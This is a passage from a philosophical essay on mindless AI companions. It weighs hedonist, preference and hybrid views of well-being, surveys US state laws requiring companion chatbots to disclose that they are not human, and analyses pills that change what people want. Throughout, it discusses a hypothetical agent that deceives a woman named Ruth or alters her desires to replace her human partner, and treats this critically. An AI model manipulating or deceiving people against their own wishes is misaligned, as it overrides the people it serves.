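The separate machines also contain ninety mindless companions, nine for each person. Some preference theorists think that a being's desires can matter morally even if it has no experiences. If the companions want their owners to be happy, and their desires count, the machines look much better than the table suggests. But one can describe even very simple programs as wanting things. A few lines of code might print as many prime numbers as possible and nothing else, and it is hard to believe that switching the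 program off would wrong it. If its desires did count, those of a trillion copies could outweigh the desires of all humanity. A preference theorist who wants to include beings without experiences needs a stricter account of what it is to want something.

### Someone who chooses the substitute knowingly

Dan is a harder case than Ruth because nobody has to deceive him. Suppose he buys a partner who feels nothing, and he is content even though he understands exactly what she is. A preference theorist will defer to him. A hedonist will too, if Dan enjoys her company at least as much as he would enjoy a human partner's and nobody else suffers. A hybrid theorist thinks Dan has lost something, but that doesn't settle what anyone may do about it.

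The hybrid view gives little support to a ban. With the same weights, Dan's relationship is worth 2 to him. If the government takes his partner away and he stays single, he has 0. If he reluctantly marries a woman who loves him but whose company he doesn't enjoy, the marriage is worth 1 to him and probably makes her unhappy. He would reach 10 only by coming to enjoy a real partner's love, and no law can make him do that. A hybrid theorist who wants to help Dan should therefore introduce him to people or try to change his mind, and let him keep his partner in the meantime.

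Yudkowsky makes a similar point at the end of *Interpersonal Entanglement*, where he admits that he can't impose on others his wish for humankind to stay together. His concession protects Dan, but it doesn't excuse the agent that moved Ruth, because Ruth does want a real family and the agent acted against that wish.

Yudkowsky also tells a story that gives a reason for caution about choices people make knowingly. A friend told him he wanted to spend a million years with mindless lovers. When Yudkowsky said the friend would get bored, the friend answered that he would modify his brain so he didn't. A couple of years later the friend had changed his mind, without having tried the lovers or the modification. If he had been able to modify his brain on the first day, he would have removed the boredom that might have led him to reconsider. Someone who defers to Dan's choice can still insist that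 Dan be able to take it back, as the users of Nozick's original machine could when they came out every two years.

Dan's choice can also affect other people. One commenter on the essay thought that mindless partners would appeal only to the self-absorbed, and another answered that the technology might improve until almost everyone chose it. If 40 men in a town of 100 single men and 100 single women chose it, at least 40 of the women would have no man in the town to marry. Those who wanted a human husband would be worse off on any of the three views. That wouldn't entitle them to marry one of the 40, since nobody owes anyone else a marriage, but it would give the town a reason to help people meet. A third commenter asked whether a mindless lover or unwanted celibacy was better for people who fail to find a partner, and thought both were pretty bad.

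### Telling people what they are talking to

Dan can choose knowingly only if someone tells him what he is choosing, and several American states now require this of companies that offer companion chatbots. New York's *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires companies to notify users that they are not communicating with a human. Users must get the notice when an interaction begins, though this need not happen more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026) sets a similar condition, while Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) requires notices for every user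 and measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. Both take effect on January 1, 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2026). For minors, Oregon also requires companies to take steps to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be sentient, and New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) prohibits deceiving minors about a chatbot's "non-sentient nature". The governor has signed that act, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The notices protect adults against deception, but adults who read them may still continue using the chatbot.

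Martha can read a notice that Leo isn't human and still not know whether it loves her. An earlier New York bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have required the notice to add that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", which is closer to what she wants to know. Section 1702 doesn't require that statement. Leaving it out may be reasonable, since a system's feelings may be less certain than the fact that it isn't human. A hedonist might regret having the notices at all, because people feel less heard when they think a reply comes from a program. Someone who supports the notices even when they make users less happy probably thinks that being right about one's companions matters for its own sake, or that people are entitled to decide for themselves whether it does.

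### Changing what people want

An agent that didn't want to deceive Ruth could alter her desires instead. It could first give her a treatment that made her prefer the copies to Tom, and tell her everything afterward. She would then be like Dan, with no false beliefs and nothing to complain about.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* examines this kind of change through a case adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson. He imagines that he is married to Sam and devoted to his family, friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove all these attachments and leave him wanting only to read about science, which he would do happily on his savings. He is already very satisfied with his life, and the pill would make him more satisfied. In Arneson's original version, the new desires are for things like casual sex, sectarian sermons and television, but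 the argument doesn't depend on what they are for.

If a person's good is just the amount of satisfaction in his life, the pill is better for Arneson. According to the essay, others should then be willing to give it to him against his will, if side effects are set aside. They could also give pills to Sam and the children so that nobody would miss Arneson. John Rawls objected that theories of this sort turn people into "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty for a life with more satisfaction. A woman who would exchange her husband on those terms doesn't seem very attached to him.

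The essay appeals to what it calls the Platinum Rule, that we should treat others as they would have us treat them. Arneson's approval after taking the pill would not satisfy this rule, because the pill would have caused that approval. If nobody gives him the pill, the version of him who would approve of it never exists, so nobody has ignored that version's wishes.

People are often wrong about what is good for them, but Arneson isn't making the same mistake as a young smoker who doesn't care about his lungs. The smoker is neglecting a desire he is going to have, since he will want healthy lungs at sixty whether or not anyone stops him smoking now, whereas Arneson will have the new desires only if he takes the pill.

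One could also forbid giving people such pills while holding that the pills are good for them. The wrong would then lie in the act, as it does when someone breaks a promise. But such a rule gives Arneson's friends no reason *for his sake* to stop somebody else from drugging him. Arneson's suggestion that we should be "neither glad nor sad" on behalf of a friend who swallowed the pill by accident has the same drawback. If we have no reason to be sad for the friend afterwards, we had no reason to prevent the accident for his sake. Yet Sam would surely have knocked the pill out of his hand, partly for his sake and not just to save their marriage.

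The essay uses preference-affecting views to explain why the pill is bad for Arneson himself. On these views, satisfying the desires people have is good, but creating new desires just to satisfy them has no value. Suppose that Arneson's attachments are all satisfied and have a total strength of 50, and that the pill would leave them unsatisfied and add new, satisfied desires with a strength of 120.

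| Which desires count | Without the pill | With the pill |
|---|---|---|
| **Old and new equally** | 50 | 120 − 50 = 70 |
| **Only those he already has** | 50 | −50 |
| **Old in full, new at half strength** | 50 | 60 − 50 = 10 |

Under the compromise in the last row, this pill is unacceptable, but one whose new desires had a strength above 200 would be acceptable. In the essay's view, even this imposes too much on people. But when applied to whole lives, the reasoning behind the essay's stricter view implies that there is no value in creating happy people for their own sake, and the essay accepts that human extinction would then matter less than many people think.

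Forrester's objection about growing up applies here too, because in the middle row a child's new interests never make up for her old desire to be an astronaut. Asking who caused the change may help. Heathwood's man stopped liking rock and roll a week before his birthday, and his friends were right to play easy listening. If a friend who owned only easy-listening records had secretly given him a pill to change his taste, he would have enjoyed the party just as much but had good reason to be angry. A theory that treats the two birthday parties differently has to take into account how people came to want what they want, as Yudkowsky does, as well as whether they get it.

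Yudkowsky doesn't oppose every change to people's desires. He bets that a few small psychological changes could remove 90% of the needless frustration from many relationships without tailoring the partners to each other. Suppose Tom's humming drives Ruth mad, and she asks for a treatment that would stop it bothering her. The treatment would change what she wants, but she asks for it because she loves Tom and wants to go on living with him. The agent's treatment, by contrast, would end her attachment to him.

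The agent could also raise a girl from birth among mindless companions and make sure she never came to want any other kind. She would have no earlier desire for the agent to override, so neither the Platinum Rule nor the middle row of the table would give grounds for objecting. If she were happy, hedonists would have no objection either. Perhaps no child could grow up without wanting somebody to be aware of her, in which case preference theorists could object. But if a child could grow up without that desire, only the hybrid theorist could say that the agent had deprived her of friendship.
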